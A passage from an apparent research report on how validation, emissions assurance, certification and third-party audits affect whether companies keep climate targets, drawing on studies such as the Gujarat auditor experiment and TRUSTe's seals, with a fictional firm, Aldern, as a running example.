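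This measure of accuracy can mislead, because a company that has cut its emissions far below the norm for its industry will look inaccurate, and an auditor who pushes unusual figures towards the norm will seem to make them more accurate. But Gipper and colleagues also used two measures based on surveys and found that companies with assurance left out fewer emissions and corrected more of their past errors.

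Two findings by Gipper and colleagues are fairly good evidence that assurance itself improves the data, even if careful companies may also be the ones that buy it. The improvement appeared only in the scope that the auditor had checked, whereas a careful company would probably keep good records for both scopes. Accuracy also improved within the same companies when three EU countries made assurance compulsory.

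Outside checks on the data don't always make it reliable. King's College London, in *Oil and gas companies found to underreport greenhouse gas emissions*, described research in which 47% of the companies that appeared to under-report said that auditors checked their sustainability reporting. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other companies said the same, and an auditor may have checked figures on staff diversity but not on emissions. *Companies' roads to a net-zero greenhouse gas footprint and related disclosure quality*, a study of heavy emitters, found that auditors had signed off every sustainability report in its sample without reservation. The companies still differed so much in what they counted and how they measured it that readers had trouble comparing them.

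### Why better data can make a company look worse

If auditors mostly find emissions that companies have left out, companies with assurance will report more than equally polluting companies without it. An investor comparing Aldern with an unaudited rival that has the same boilers and the same forgotten drying plant will think Aldern is dirtier. MIT Sloan's *Without the use of third-party auditors in carbon reporting, companies report lower* (2024), a press release on the work of Berg and colleagues, warns that investors who take unaudited figures at face value will penalise companies that are serious about cutting emissions.

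In *External assurance of carbon disclosures indicates possible underestimates in reported European corporate emissions data*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Papadopoulos (2023) looked for this pattern in Europe. He compared companies with and without assurance from 2017 to 2021, giving more weight to those that resembled the other group in size, debt and similar characteristics. He estimated that average reported Scope 1 emissions would be 4.5% to almost 8% higher if every company had assurance than if none did. He found little or no difference for Scope 2, perhaps because companies can calculate these emissions from electricity bills and contracts, which leave less room for error.

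Papadopoulos's Scope 1 result agrees with that of Berg and colleagues that assured companies report higher emissions, but the size of his estimate is doubtful. He analysed the logarithm of emissions, and his percentages appear to be shares of the average logarithm, which is about 10. If that is right, 4.5% means an increase of 0.45 in the logarithm, or reported emissions that are 57% higher, and 8% means that they more than double. It seems unlikely that unassured companies leave out that much. A gap this large more likely comes from differences between the companies, since his models separate utilities, materials and energy from all other sectors but treat an airline and a hotel chain as the same kind of business.

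The same problem may affect the studies of validated targets in the previous section. In Berg and colleagues' data, auditors had checked about 75% of the figures from companies with a target, compared with 31% of those from other companies. If companies tend to hire their first auditor around the time they adopt a target, the auditor's corrections will raise their reported emissions and hide part of any real cut. The studies could then have underestimated the effect of targets.

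### Falls on paper

Assurance could lead to real cuts. Once the auditor finds the drying plant, Aldern's managers know of 8,000 tonnes of emissions they can try to reduce, and they can no longer meet their target by leaving the plant out. But companies with assurance could report faster cuts for other reasons.

Companies choose whether to buy assurance, just as they choose whether to set a target. A company that expects its emissions to fall has more to gain from proving it, and may also be better managed. Berg and colleagues compared different companies rather than the same company before and after its first audit, so any lasting difference between companies that buy assurance and those that don't would look like an effect of assurance. They treat assurance mainly as a signal, and Berg told MIT Sloan that it is one indication of serious intent.

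The auditor's corrections can also distort the comparison. Suppose that Aldern emitted 89,000 tonnes in 2024, 86,000 in 2025 and 83,000 in 2026. It reported only 81,000 for 2024 because it left out the drying plant, and its first auditor, hired in 2025, corrected the omission from that year's figures onward. Aldern's reported emissions therefore rose by 6% between 2024 and 2025 and fell by 3.5% the following year. Berg and colleagues relate a company's assurance status in one year to the change in its emissions over the next, so they would link the rise to a lack of assurance and the fall to assurance, although Aldern's real emissions fell at almost the same rate in both years.

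This could account for a good part of the result. If one in ten companies without assurance hires its first auditor each year, and their reported intensity then jumps by 10%, average growth in the unassured group rises by one percentage point. That would be almost a third of the 3.3% that Berg and colleagues found. In their data, carbon intensity does increase when companies first obtain assurance. The problem disappears if a company corrects its earlier figures and the data provider uses the corrected ones, but it isn't clear how often that happens.

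The first audited figure may also be too high. If Aldern has no record of how much gas a kiln burned, the auditor may insist on a cautious estimate. When Aldern installs a meter a year later, the reported figure drops even if the kiln burns as much gas as before.

### Certified green bonds

Research on green bonds has the same difficulty. A company that issues a green bond borrows money and commits to spending it on environmental projects. It can pay a third party to certify the bond. Under the Climate Bonds Standard, the certifier first checks that the projects are eligible and that the company can track the money, and later checks that the money went to those projects. These checks don't cover the company's emissions target or its emissions data.

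*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) matched 225 listed companies that issued green bonds with similar companies that issued ordinary ones. The 132 green issuers with emissions data emitted an average of about 101 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million dollars of assets. Companies that issued certified bonds then lowered this figure by 14.4 tonnes relative to their matches. For companies that issued uncertified bonds, the estimated fall was 2.1 tonnes and not statistically significant.

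We can't confidently credit the certifier with the difference of about 12 tonnes. The estimate for uncertified bonds is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 tonnes to a rise of about 7, and the difference between the two estimates falls just short of statistical significance if we treat them as independent.

Flammer doesn't claim that the bonds caused the cuts. The average bond raised $0.26 billion, while the average issuer had $33.5 billion in assets, so the projects they funded were probably too small to cut a whole company's emissions by that much. She reads the bonds as a signal of commitment, and certification as a stronger signal because it costs more. On that reading, the certifier helps investors recognise companies that were going to cut their emissions anyway.

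Later studies disagree on whether emissions fall at all. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Companies and the Market Respond to the Issuance of Green Bonds* (2023) summarises a study that found no change in emissions after companies announced green bonds. In *Rethinking the Value and Emission Implications of Green Bonds*, Aswani and Rajgopal (2025) found no significant reduction among issuers that had high emissions beforehand.

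Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez (2025) avoided part of the problem in *The carbon footprint of green bonds* by studying the projects themselves. Using data on 280 European bonds, they estimated how much carbon dioxide each project avoided per euro invested. They found no evidence that certified bonds paid for more carbon-efficient projects. They caution that companies with certified bonds may differ from those without. Still, if certification improved the choice of projects, one would expect certified bonds to avoid more carbon dioxide per euro.

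### What evidence would settle the question

To rule out emissions falls that exist only on paper, researchers need data that don't depend on whether the company chose to have an auditor. The EU's emissions trading system could supply some. It requires outside verification of emissions from plants such as power stations and steelworks, and the check is equally strict whether or not their owners buy assurance for the rest of the company. If emissions from these plants began to fall faster after their owners first obtained company-wide assurance, corrections to the owners' emissions accounts could not explain it. These data would not cover a company's other emissions.

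Selection would remain a problem, since the owners who bought assurance might already have been planning to cut emissions. Researchers therefore also need to study companies that were required to buy it, and could use the mandates that Gipper and colleagues used to study accuracy. If plant emissions fell faster at companies that a mandate forced to hire an auditor than at similar companies it didn't cover, that would be much stronger evidence that assurance reduces emissions than anything available now.

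Comparing assurance with validation is harder because it requires some companies with each check alone, some with both and some with neither. SBTi's new rules will make validation without assurance rarer, since large companies will need assurance to get a target validated. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the size threshold, but that threshold also determines which companies must set a Scope 3 target, so they might mistake the effect of one requirement for the effect of the other. SBTi could run a cleaner test by paying for yearly assurance at a randomly chosen half of the smaller companies that apply.

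### What each check can do

Suppose Aldern emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year but reported 110,000. SBTi validates a cut of 42%, which gives a target of 63,800 tonnes. Aldern can meet this target by cutting its real emissions only 36%, or less if it also leaves the drying plant out of the final figure. Validation alone wouldn't prevent this, because SBTi has largely accepted inventories as companies submit them. An auditor could find both errors, but would have no reason to object if Aldern had promised a cut of only 5%.

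Validation therefore constrains what a company promises, and assurance constrains what it can later claim about its emissions. Neither check requires Aldern to replace a boiler. With both, outsiders can see whether Aldern has missed a worthwhile target, but this will put pressure on its managers only if missing the target harms the company.

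## Are firms rewarded for meeting their targets or only for announcing them?

Companies that announce a climate target get better environmental ratings, more favorable press coverage and probably a slightly higher share price. Researchers have found little sign that companies lose anything by missing a target, although the researchers could easily have overlooked a modest loss. Most companies whose targets ended in 2020 still reported meeting them, so either the targets were easy to meet or the companies had other reasons to meet them.

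### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose Aldern's managers care only about money. In 2028 they realise that the company will miss its target unless it replaces more gas boilers, which would cost €10 million more than it would save. They will replace the boilers only if

p × L ≥ A

where *p* is the chance that someone who matters to Aldern notices the miss, *L* is what Aldern would then lose, and *A* is the net cost of meeting the target, here €10 million. If the chance of being noticed is one in two, the loss must be at least €20 million.

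The reward for announcing the target does not appear in this condition. Call it *R*. If Aldern announces the target and meets it, it ends up with R − A. If it announces the target and misses, it ends up on average with R − p × L. Aldern gets R either way, so R can't affect the choice between the two. (Any part of R that Aldern would forfeit when caught counts towards L.)

R does affect whether Aldern announces a target. Aldern gains by announcing if R is larger than the smaller of A and p × L. When the penalty is weak, more companies therefore announce targets, including some that don't expect to meet them.

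Different outside checks change different terms in the condition. Validation can raise A by making a target more ambitious, but it may also raise L by making a broken promise more embarrassing. Assurance and achievement checks raise p. A verifier has little influence over L unless it can take away something the company values.

### The targets that ended in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu tracked 1,041 companies that had told CDP they would cut their Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions by 2020. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

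| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before reporting its outcome. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But companies would have missed 63% of the disappeared targets whose outcomes Jiang and colleagues could work out from emissions. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

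The companies reported their own outcomes, so the 633 successes may include some that an auditor would have rejected. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure.

The media covered only three failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their reports. Journalists seem to have relied on companies to disclose their failures, so a company could lower p by not reporting a missed target.

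If media coverage were the only way a missed target could be noticed, p would be 3/88, or about 3.4%. With A at €10 million, L would have to be about €293 million, nearly 60% of Aldern's annual revenue of €500 million. The share of misses that the media covered could be even lower. If 63% of all the disappeared targets would have been missed, there were about 290 misses, of which journalists noticed three, and L would have to be about €970 million.

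However, banks, customers and rating agencies can find out about a missed target without media coverage, by reading the company's CDP response. Jiang and colleagues also searched only for headlines with certain words, and only up to the end of 2021, less than three months after CDP gave investors the 2020 data. The chance that someone important to the company notices a miss is therefore probably well above 3.4%, but nobody knows by how much.

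### What investors and raters react to

Jiang and colleagues then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them and found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. Among American companies, those that missed their targets did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders either. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that missed unambitious targets.

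Announcing the targets brought companies more favourable media coverage and higher environmental scores from two agencies, but share prices didn't respond significantly. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51.

In the March 2026 version of their study of American companies, Bauer and colleagues did find that share prices rose by 0.14% to 0.34% on the day of a pledge, with the larger increases for a company's first pledge. For a company worth €10 billion, that is a gain of €14 million to €34 million. Other environmental news also raised share prices, though by less, so part of the gain may come from attention alone.

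The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Jiang and colleagues had share-price data for only 90 announcements. One of Bauer and colleagues' estimates, based on 842 first pledges, had a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points. With 90 announcements, the standard error would have been about 0.32 points, so a rise of a third of a percent would have been indistinguishable from ordinary share-price movements.

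The same problem affects the result for missed targets. With only 88 failures, researchers would probably fail to detect an average fall of 0.5% in market value. For a company worth €10 billion, that is €50 million, five times the cost of Aldern's boilers. The average includes failures that nobody noticed, so it estimates p × L directly. The lack of a significant reaction therefore doesn't show that missing a target is cheaper than meeting it.

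Two cases suggest that the loss can be large when a failure makes headlines. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, after adjusting for market movements. Shareholders at both companies filed environmental proposals the following year. A 5% fall would cost a €6 billion company about €300 million, enough to satisfy the condition even if p is 3/88. But share prices often move this much in two weeks for other reasons, and two cases can't show how much of the fall the missed targets caused.

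Bauer and colleagues are more optimistic about the incentives. They found that share prices rose by an estimated 0.15% after pledges that described specific investments, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04% after pledges without specifics. If investors can tell the difference, a company can't earn much of R without a serious plan. But the evidence for this is weak, because the second estimate is so imprecise that the two don't differ significantly.

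Bauer and colleagues' stronger evidence is that, five years after making pledges, companies had emissions about 14% lower than companies that made none. They think that pledges reveal plans companies already had, and that investors pay more for the shares because they have good reason to expect the cuts. They don't claim that the pledges caused the cuts. Existing plans would explain why many companies keep their promises despite weak penalties. But the share price rises when a company announces its plan, so the rise gives the company little reason to continue if the plan later becomes more expensive.

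### Investors who ask for targets

Investors can also raise L by voting against directors or selling their shares. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors founded in December 2017, presses about 170 large emitters to act on climate change. At its peak in 2023, it had more than 700 members, which together managed $68 trillion.

In *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, Hastreiter (2024) compared these companies with other large emitters before and after the coalition began work. He measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a megawatt-hour of electricity, rather than per unit of revenue, so price changes could not distort the results.

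He found no effect on emissions intensity between 2014 and 2022. The estimate was a rise of 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a company and its sector's average). Its standard error was 0.05, which leaves little room for a large improvement. The companies' targets did become more ambitious, but only for distant years:

| Target year | Change in the emissions intensity that companies promised, in standard deviations |
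|---|---|
| 2025 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| 2035 | −0.25 |
| 2050 | −0.60 |

Managers who set a target for 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can tell whether the company met it, and their successors will bear most of the cost. A manager motivated by money would therefore give investors a distant target like this.

The investors may not have caused even this change. The coalition chose its first 100 companies purely by their emissions, and these did not tighten their targets significantly. The significant effect came from a second group of 61 companies, which investors had picked using their own knowledge. The investors may have picked companies that were about to adopt stricter targets anyway, or companies they expected to listen.

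Hastreiter also points out that the coalition focused on targets at first and that changes to operations take time. Companies outside the group may have responded to the same pressure, which would hide part of the effect. Still, five years of pressure from investors with trillions of dollars made no visible difference to emissions.

### Commitments that lapsed

A company that expects to miss a target can also drop it before it comes due, as an AI developer can rewrite a demanding rule in its safety framework before the rule applies. Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a carbon price. They suggest that companies there face more pressure to meet their targets, which makes quietly dropping a target less damaging than missing it. If so, a verifier that checks only the targets still in place when they come due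 may encourage companies to withdraw those they expect to miss.

SBTi has tried to make it public when companies miss the two-year deadline for submitting a target. It used to remove their commitments from its list without saying so. According to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges*, a policy change in January 2023 led it to mark them "commitment removed" instead.

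On 7 March 2024, SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies that had joined its 2019–2021 campaign (*Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed*). That was 41% of the 590 companies that had made net-zero pledges, by the count in Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*. The 239 included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart, and edie also names Diageo and Marks & Spencer.

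These companies had missed a deadline for submitting a target, which is a milder failure than missing a target. About 60% of them still had near-term targets. Microsoft pointed to its validated near-term target and said its goals had not changed (*On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment*, 2024).

Some had reasonable excuses. BSR's *1.5°C Targets*, from an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, lists doubts about whether the targets were feasible and the fact that SBTi had published its net-zero guidance after companies had committed. (BSR puts the number of removed commitments at 284, but SBTi's own figure is 239.)

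In this case p was close to 1, because SBTi published the names and the press reported them. Yet Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 companies had since gotten a net-zero target validated. Some of the others were using different guidelines, and those without a net-zero target mostly declined to comment.

A company could clear the "removed" label by having a target approved. The other 222 apparently preferred keeping the label to obtaining a validated net-zero target and trying to meet it. Some may have been waiting for SBTi's new rules, and a near-term target probably protected many of them from criticism. But if naming companies were enough to make them comply, more than 7% should have had a target approved after being removed.

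### The targets for 2030

Many current targets end in 2030, and a large share of them may be in trouble. Tonello, in *Emission Impossible* (July 2026), presents data from The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, on companies in the S&P 500 share index. Among those with a target for the scope in question, the following shares reported flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025:

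| Emissions | Share of companies with flat or rising emissions |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 58% |
| Scope 2 | 40% |
| Scope 3 | 62% |

If Aldern's emissions had stayed at their 2021 level of 95,800 tonnes until 2025, it would have to cut 7,560 tonnes a year to reach 58,000 by 2030, compared with 4,200 a year under its original plan.

As Tonello notes, these figures don't prove that any company will miss its target. A company with a base year of 2015 may have made most of its cuts before 2021. Some targets limit only emissions per unit of product. 2021 is also an awkward starting point because the pandemic was still holding down output in some industries.

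In a Conference Board poll, only 24% of sustainability executives were confident about most of their companies' targets. Asked what might lead their company to change or delay a target, 55% named costs, returns or competition for capital. Many companies set their targets when borrowing was cheaper, and climate projects now compete for money with investments such as AI. In terms of the condition, A has risen since the companies received R.

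However, p may be higher in 2030 than it was in 2020. About seven in ten S&P 500 companies had assurance for their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024. Fewer companies will therefore be able to hide a missed target in unreliable data, though they can still stop mentioning the target.

### Reasons that the condition leaves out

Penalties alone don't easily explain why 633 companies reported meeting their 2020 targets. For some, A was probably zero or less. A company that saves money by insulating its factory, or whose electricity supplier closes a coal plant, may meet a modest target without any pressure. Others may have had motives that the condition leaves out or that a study of newspapers and share prices would miss.

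One is the company's own staff. Tonello warns that employees may react strongly when a company changes a target in a way that contradicts its earlier statements. Aldern's engineers know which boilers the company bought, so p is close to 1 for them. If some of them would leave over a broken promise, the cost of replacing them is part of L. Others may push for the new boilers because they want the company to keep its word, and L does not include that pressure.

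A target can also change what managers do even if no outsider is watching. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which holds that people usually perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. For this to work, they must accept the goal, be able to reach it and get feedback on their progress.

On this theory, validation could help by making Aldern's goal harder and more precise, and accurate yearly emissions data would supply the feedback. But much of the evidence comes from individuals and small groups working on fairly short tasks, while Aldern's target takes ten years and needs money from its board. A manager who is 500 tonnes short may also adjust the reported figures instead of cutting emissions, which is a reason to have the data assured.

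Customers' reactions to a missed target can matter more to a company than press coverage. Tonello mentions that companies may use suppliers' targets in their purchasing scorecards and that suppliers' emissions affect the companies' own Scope 3 inventories. Suppose a hotel chain's orders bring Aldern a profit of €3 million a year. If the chain asks for audited emissions and will buy elsewhere once Aldern misses its target, p is close to 1 and Aldern stands to lose €15 million over five years. That is more than the €10 million the boilers would cost, even without press coverage.

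Whether this works depends on how the purchasing rule is worded. If the hotel chain has an engagement target for its own Scope 3 emissions, it may ask only whether Aldern has a validated target. Aldern can then miss the target, set a new one and keep the contract.

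## Does it matter who appoints and pays the verifier?

Who appoints and pays the verifier matters a good deal when a company can hire whichever auditor will give it the best report. In the strongest experiment, a new way of appointing, paying and checking auditors cut their false reports by about four-fifths, and the plants they audited polluted less. But the experiment changed several things at once, and the reports went to a regulator that could shut plants down. Companies that apply to SBTi pay for their own validation, and there is little evidence on whether this makes the reviewers lenient.

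### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. They needed a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors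 therefore can't have taken all the measurements. An auditor has no reason to pay for laboratory tests if it has already agreed on the result with the plant.

To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places in a sample of these plants. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

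### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
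| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed, on average about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers' |

Each change would probably have been weak without the others. If only the fee had risen, an auditor could have kept the extra money or handed some of it back to the plant. If auditors had only been assigned at random, the fee might still have been too low to pay for the tests. And if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable to an auditor even if some measurements were repeated.

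Under the new system, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. One measure of water pollution is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that organic waste in the water uses up. At plants whose water got no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. If the average effect on water pollution applied to this measure too, it would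 have fallen by about 60 milligrams per litre.

This is much better evidence than any of the studies of assured emissions data. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so selection can't explain the result, and the engineers' measurements didn't depend on what the auditors had written. But the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with falls of between 0.02 and 0.41 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

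### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

Although pollution fell, the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The reductions came from the plants that were furthest above it.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit. It did so in over 70% of cases where the plant was at more than ten times the limit. In the earlier condition, p × L ≥ A, honest audits raised *p*, the chance that someone important notices the violation, for every plant. But *L*, the loss that follows, was large only for the worst polluters, so only they had good reason to spend money on cleaning up.

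In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected about one plant in ten from its utilities. A voluntary scheme has no such penalties, and SBTi can at most take a company off a list. If Aldern got an honest auditor in place of a friendly one, outsiders would learn more about its emissions, but Aldern would buy new boilers only if some of those outsiders acted on what they learned. Aldern could also leave the scheme if it expected a bad report. Gujarat's plants had much less freedom to leave, yet about 30% of them submitted no audit in a typical year.

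Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. But the pollution levels auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump under the old system. There were also tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system if the engineers had recently repeated their readings. Both findings suggest that checking the auditors accounted for part of the improvement.

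Gujarat's regulator kept the experiment's changes to how auditors are appointed and paid. New guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the experiment. The regulator also acted on the recommendation to fix the fee in advance, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

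### Factories that pay for their own inspection

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers to check for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits. The brand pays for some audits and the supplier pays for others. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used this difference in a study of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same large auditing company. They compared each factory's audits with one another, so lasting differences between good and bad factories could not distort the results.

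The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Several features of the audit went with more or fewer:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |

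Who paid made a difference of less than a tenth, which is small next to the false reports in Gujarat. One reason may be that most of these factories had less power over their auditors. The brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a factory with a bad report usually couldn't choose a more lenient auditor next time. If so, who appoints the auditor matters more than who pays, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

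Short and colleagues also could not observe the true number of violations. Brands may have made suppliers pay in years when the brands expected few problems, although interviews with the auditing company gave no sign of this. Some of what looks like a conflict of interest may also be ordinary human limitation. An auditor who returns to a factory may have grown friendly with its managers, or may look for the problems that turned up last time. Sending a different auditor would help with both, while paying the auditor from a central pool would not help with either.

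### Seals that attract the wrong firms

A verifier that depends on fees can do harm even if it never lies about a customer. If its standards are low, the firms that most need a good reputation will come to it.

Suppose there are 1,000 online shops, of which 100 are dishonest. An honest shop with loyal customers gains little from a seal of approval, so only a fifth of the 900 honest shops apply. The dishonest shops have more to gain, so three-fifths apply. If the certifier accepts everyone, 240 shops get the seal, and 60 of them, or 25%, are dishonest. Only about 5% of the shops without the seal are dishonest, so a customer would be safer buying from one of those.

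The seal is evidence that a shop is honest only if honest shops are more likely to have it than dishonest ones. Here 20% of honest shops have the seal and 60% of dishonest shops apply for it, so the certifier must reject more than two-thirds of the dishonest applicants to keep the share of dishonest shops with a seal below 20%. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among real websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, charged sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman compared the sites it certified with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

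| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

Large commercial sites can fail such tests in more ways than a simple page of text can, and their owners are also more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe did little to check how its members behaved and relied largely on what they reported about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

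TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. The rejection rate is a weak defence. In the invented example, if the certifier turned away 12% of applicants and all of them were dishonest, about 15% of the shops with a seal would still be dishonest, against 9% of those without one. The required changes are a stronger defence, because a seal can improve the sites that apply even if it attracts worse sites than average. TRUSTe's rules also covered privacy and did not restrict junk mail or bundled software, so some sites that SiteAdvisor marked down were keeping every promise they had made, though shoppers who saw the seal were unlikely to know what the rules left out.

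A rival seal from BBBOnLine appeared more reliable. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too few to rule out chance. Firms had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But applicants faced long delays, few joined, and BBBOnLine later stopped accepting new applicants. Customers learn more from a strict seal, but it may cover very few firms.

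SBTi doesn't seem to have attracted the worst polluters, since Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with high emissions were less likely to sign up. But a company that doesn't intend to keep its promise could still join. It risks little by accepting a steep target if nobody will check the result, and its past emissions won't reveal its intentions. Early good members can also give a label a reputation that later, less trustworthy members benefit from. Of the 61 sites TRUSTe had certified by July 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but by January 2006 the share was 3.4% of 1,554.

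### SBTi's reviewers and their customers

SBTi Services' income depends on how many companies apply for validation. Green.earth reported that validation requests had risen by 60% in nine months when SBTi Services opened its online portal, which lists the pricing tiers.

Until recently, SBTi both wrote the standard and validated companies' targets against it. Sustainability Beat's *SBTi unveils ‘major transformation’ to validation services* (2023) reported SBTi's plan to move validation into a separate entity so that its evaluations would be fair and impartial. SBTi's *Validation services* describes that entity, SBTi Services, as "a distinct legal entity" that operates independently of the standard-setter. The split makes it harder for someone at SBTi to pressure a reviewer about a particular company, but the financial conflict remains because applicants still pay SBTi Services, which SBTi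 wholly owns.

Even so, SBTi's reviewers probably have less room to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors had. Much of the standard is arithmetic, and SBTi publishes the approved targets, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. A company whose target fails also can't take it to a more lenient validator of the same standard. That could change under Version 2, which provides for validation bodies that SBTi recognises. If companies can choose among several, some may look for the most lenient one.

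Pressure from paying customers would more likely show up in the standard itself. SBTi's decision in April 2026 to relax the required cuts could be an example, but an organisation that cared only about emissions might have done the same.

The emissions data are more exposed because, even where Version 2 requires assurance, the company still hires its own auditor. The auditor must be accredited, but Gujarat's auditors also had official certificates. A large international audit firm should be more careful than a small Indian one because it has more to lose from a scandal. However, Duflo and colleagues point out that concern for their reputations has not always kept large American firms' reports reliable.

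SBTi could copy the cheapest part of the experiment by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of validations and emissions audits, and publishing how often the second result differed from the first. Companies could still choose their own auditors.

### The dispute over carbon credits

In 2024 SBTi's staff and board disagreed publicly over the content of the standard. The dispute began on 9 April, when SBTi (2024) published a statement by its board of trustees about environmental attribute certificates, which include carbon credits. The board said that SBTi "has decided to extend their use" for Scope 3 emissions beyond the existing limits. Under that change, Aldern might have bought credits from a forest project instead of finding a sawmill with lower emissions.

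The announcement surprised most of the staff, according to Trellis, which published their letter of protest. The signers, who included members of the team that validated targets, warned that lobbyists and conflicts of interest could influence SBTi's decisions. ESG Today's *SBTi Clarifies that “No Change Has Been Made”* adds that staff reportedly called for the chief executive and board members to resign.

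Outside critics objected to the procedure as much as to the credits. NewClimate Institute (2024) complained that the board had bypassed its staff, who were still assessing the evidence on whether credits work. Carbon Market Watch (2024), a campaign group, said it was not clear that the board had consulted the Technical Council, the expert panel that reviews SBTi's standards.

On 12 April SBTi replied that its standards had not changed, and that any change would go through research, drafting, public consultation and approval by the Technical Council before the board could adopt it. A week later SBTi (2024) called the original statement a "strategic steer" within the board's remit, and regretted that it was "open to misinterpretation". That description is hard to reconcile with the original statement, which announced a decision and promised draft rules by July. No standard had changed, but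 the board had announced the outcome before the experts had finished their work.

None of this shows that the board was serving paying customers. Looser rules would have made validation easier to get and might have brought in more fees, but people outside SBTi also argued for credits on climate grounds. The Nature Conservancy's *Joint Open Letter on the Use of High-Quality Carbon Credits* (2024) backed limited, near-term use of credits for Scope 3, with safeguards.

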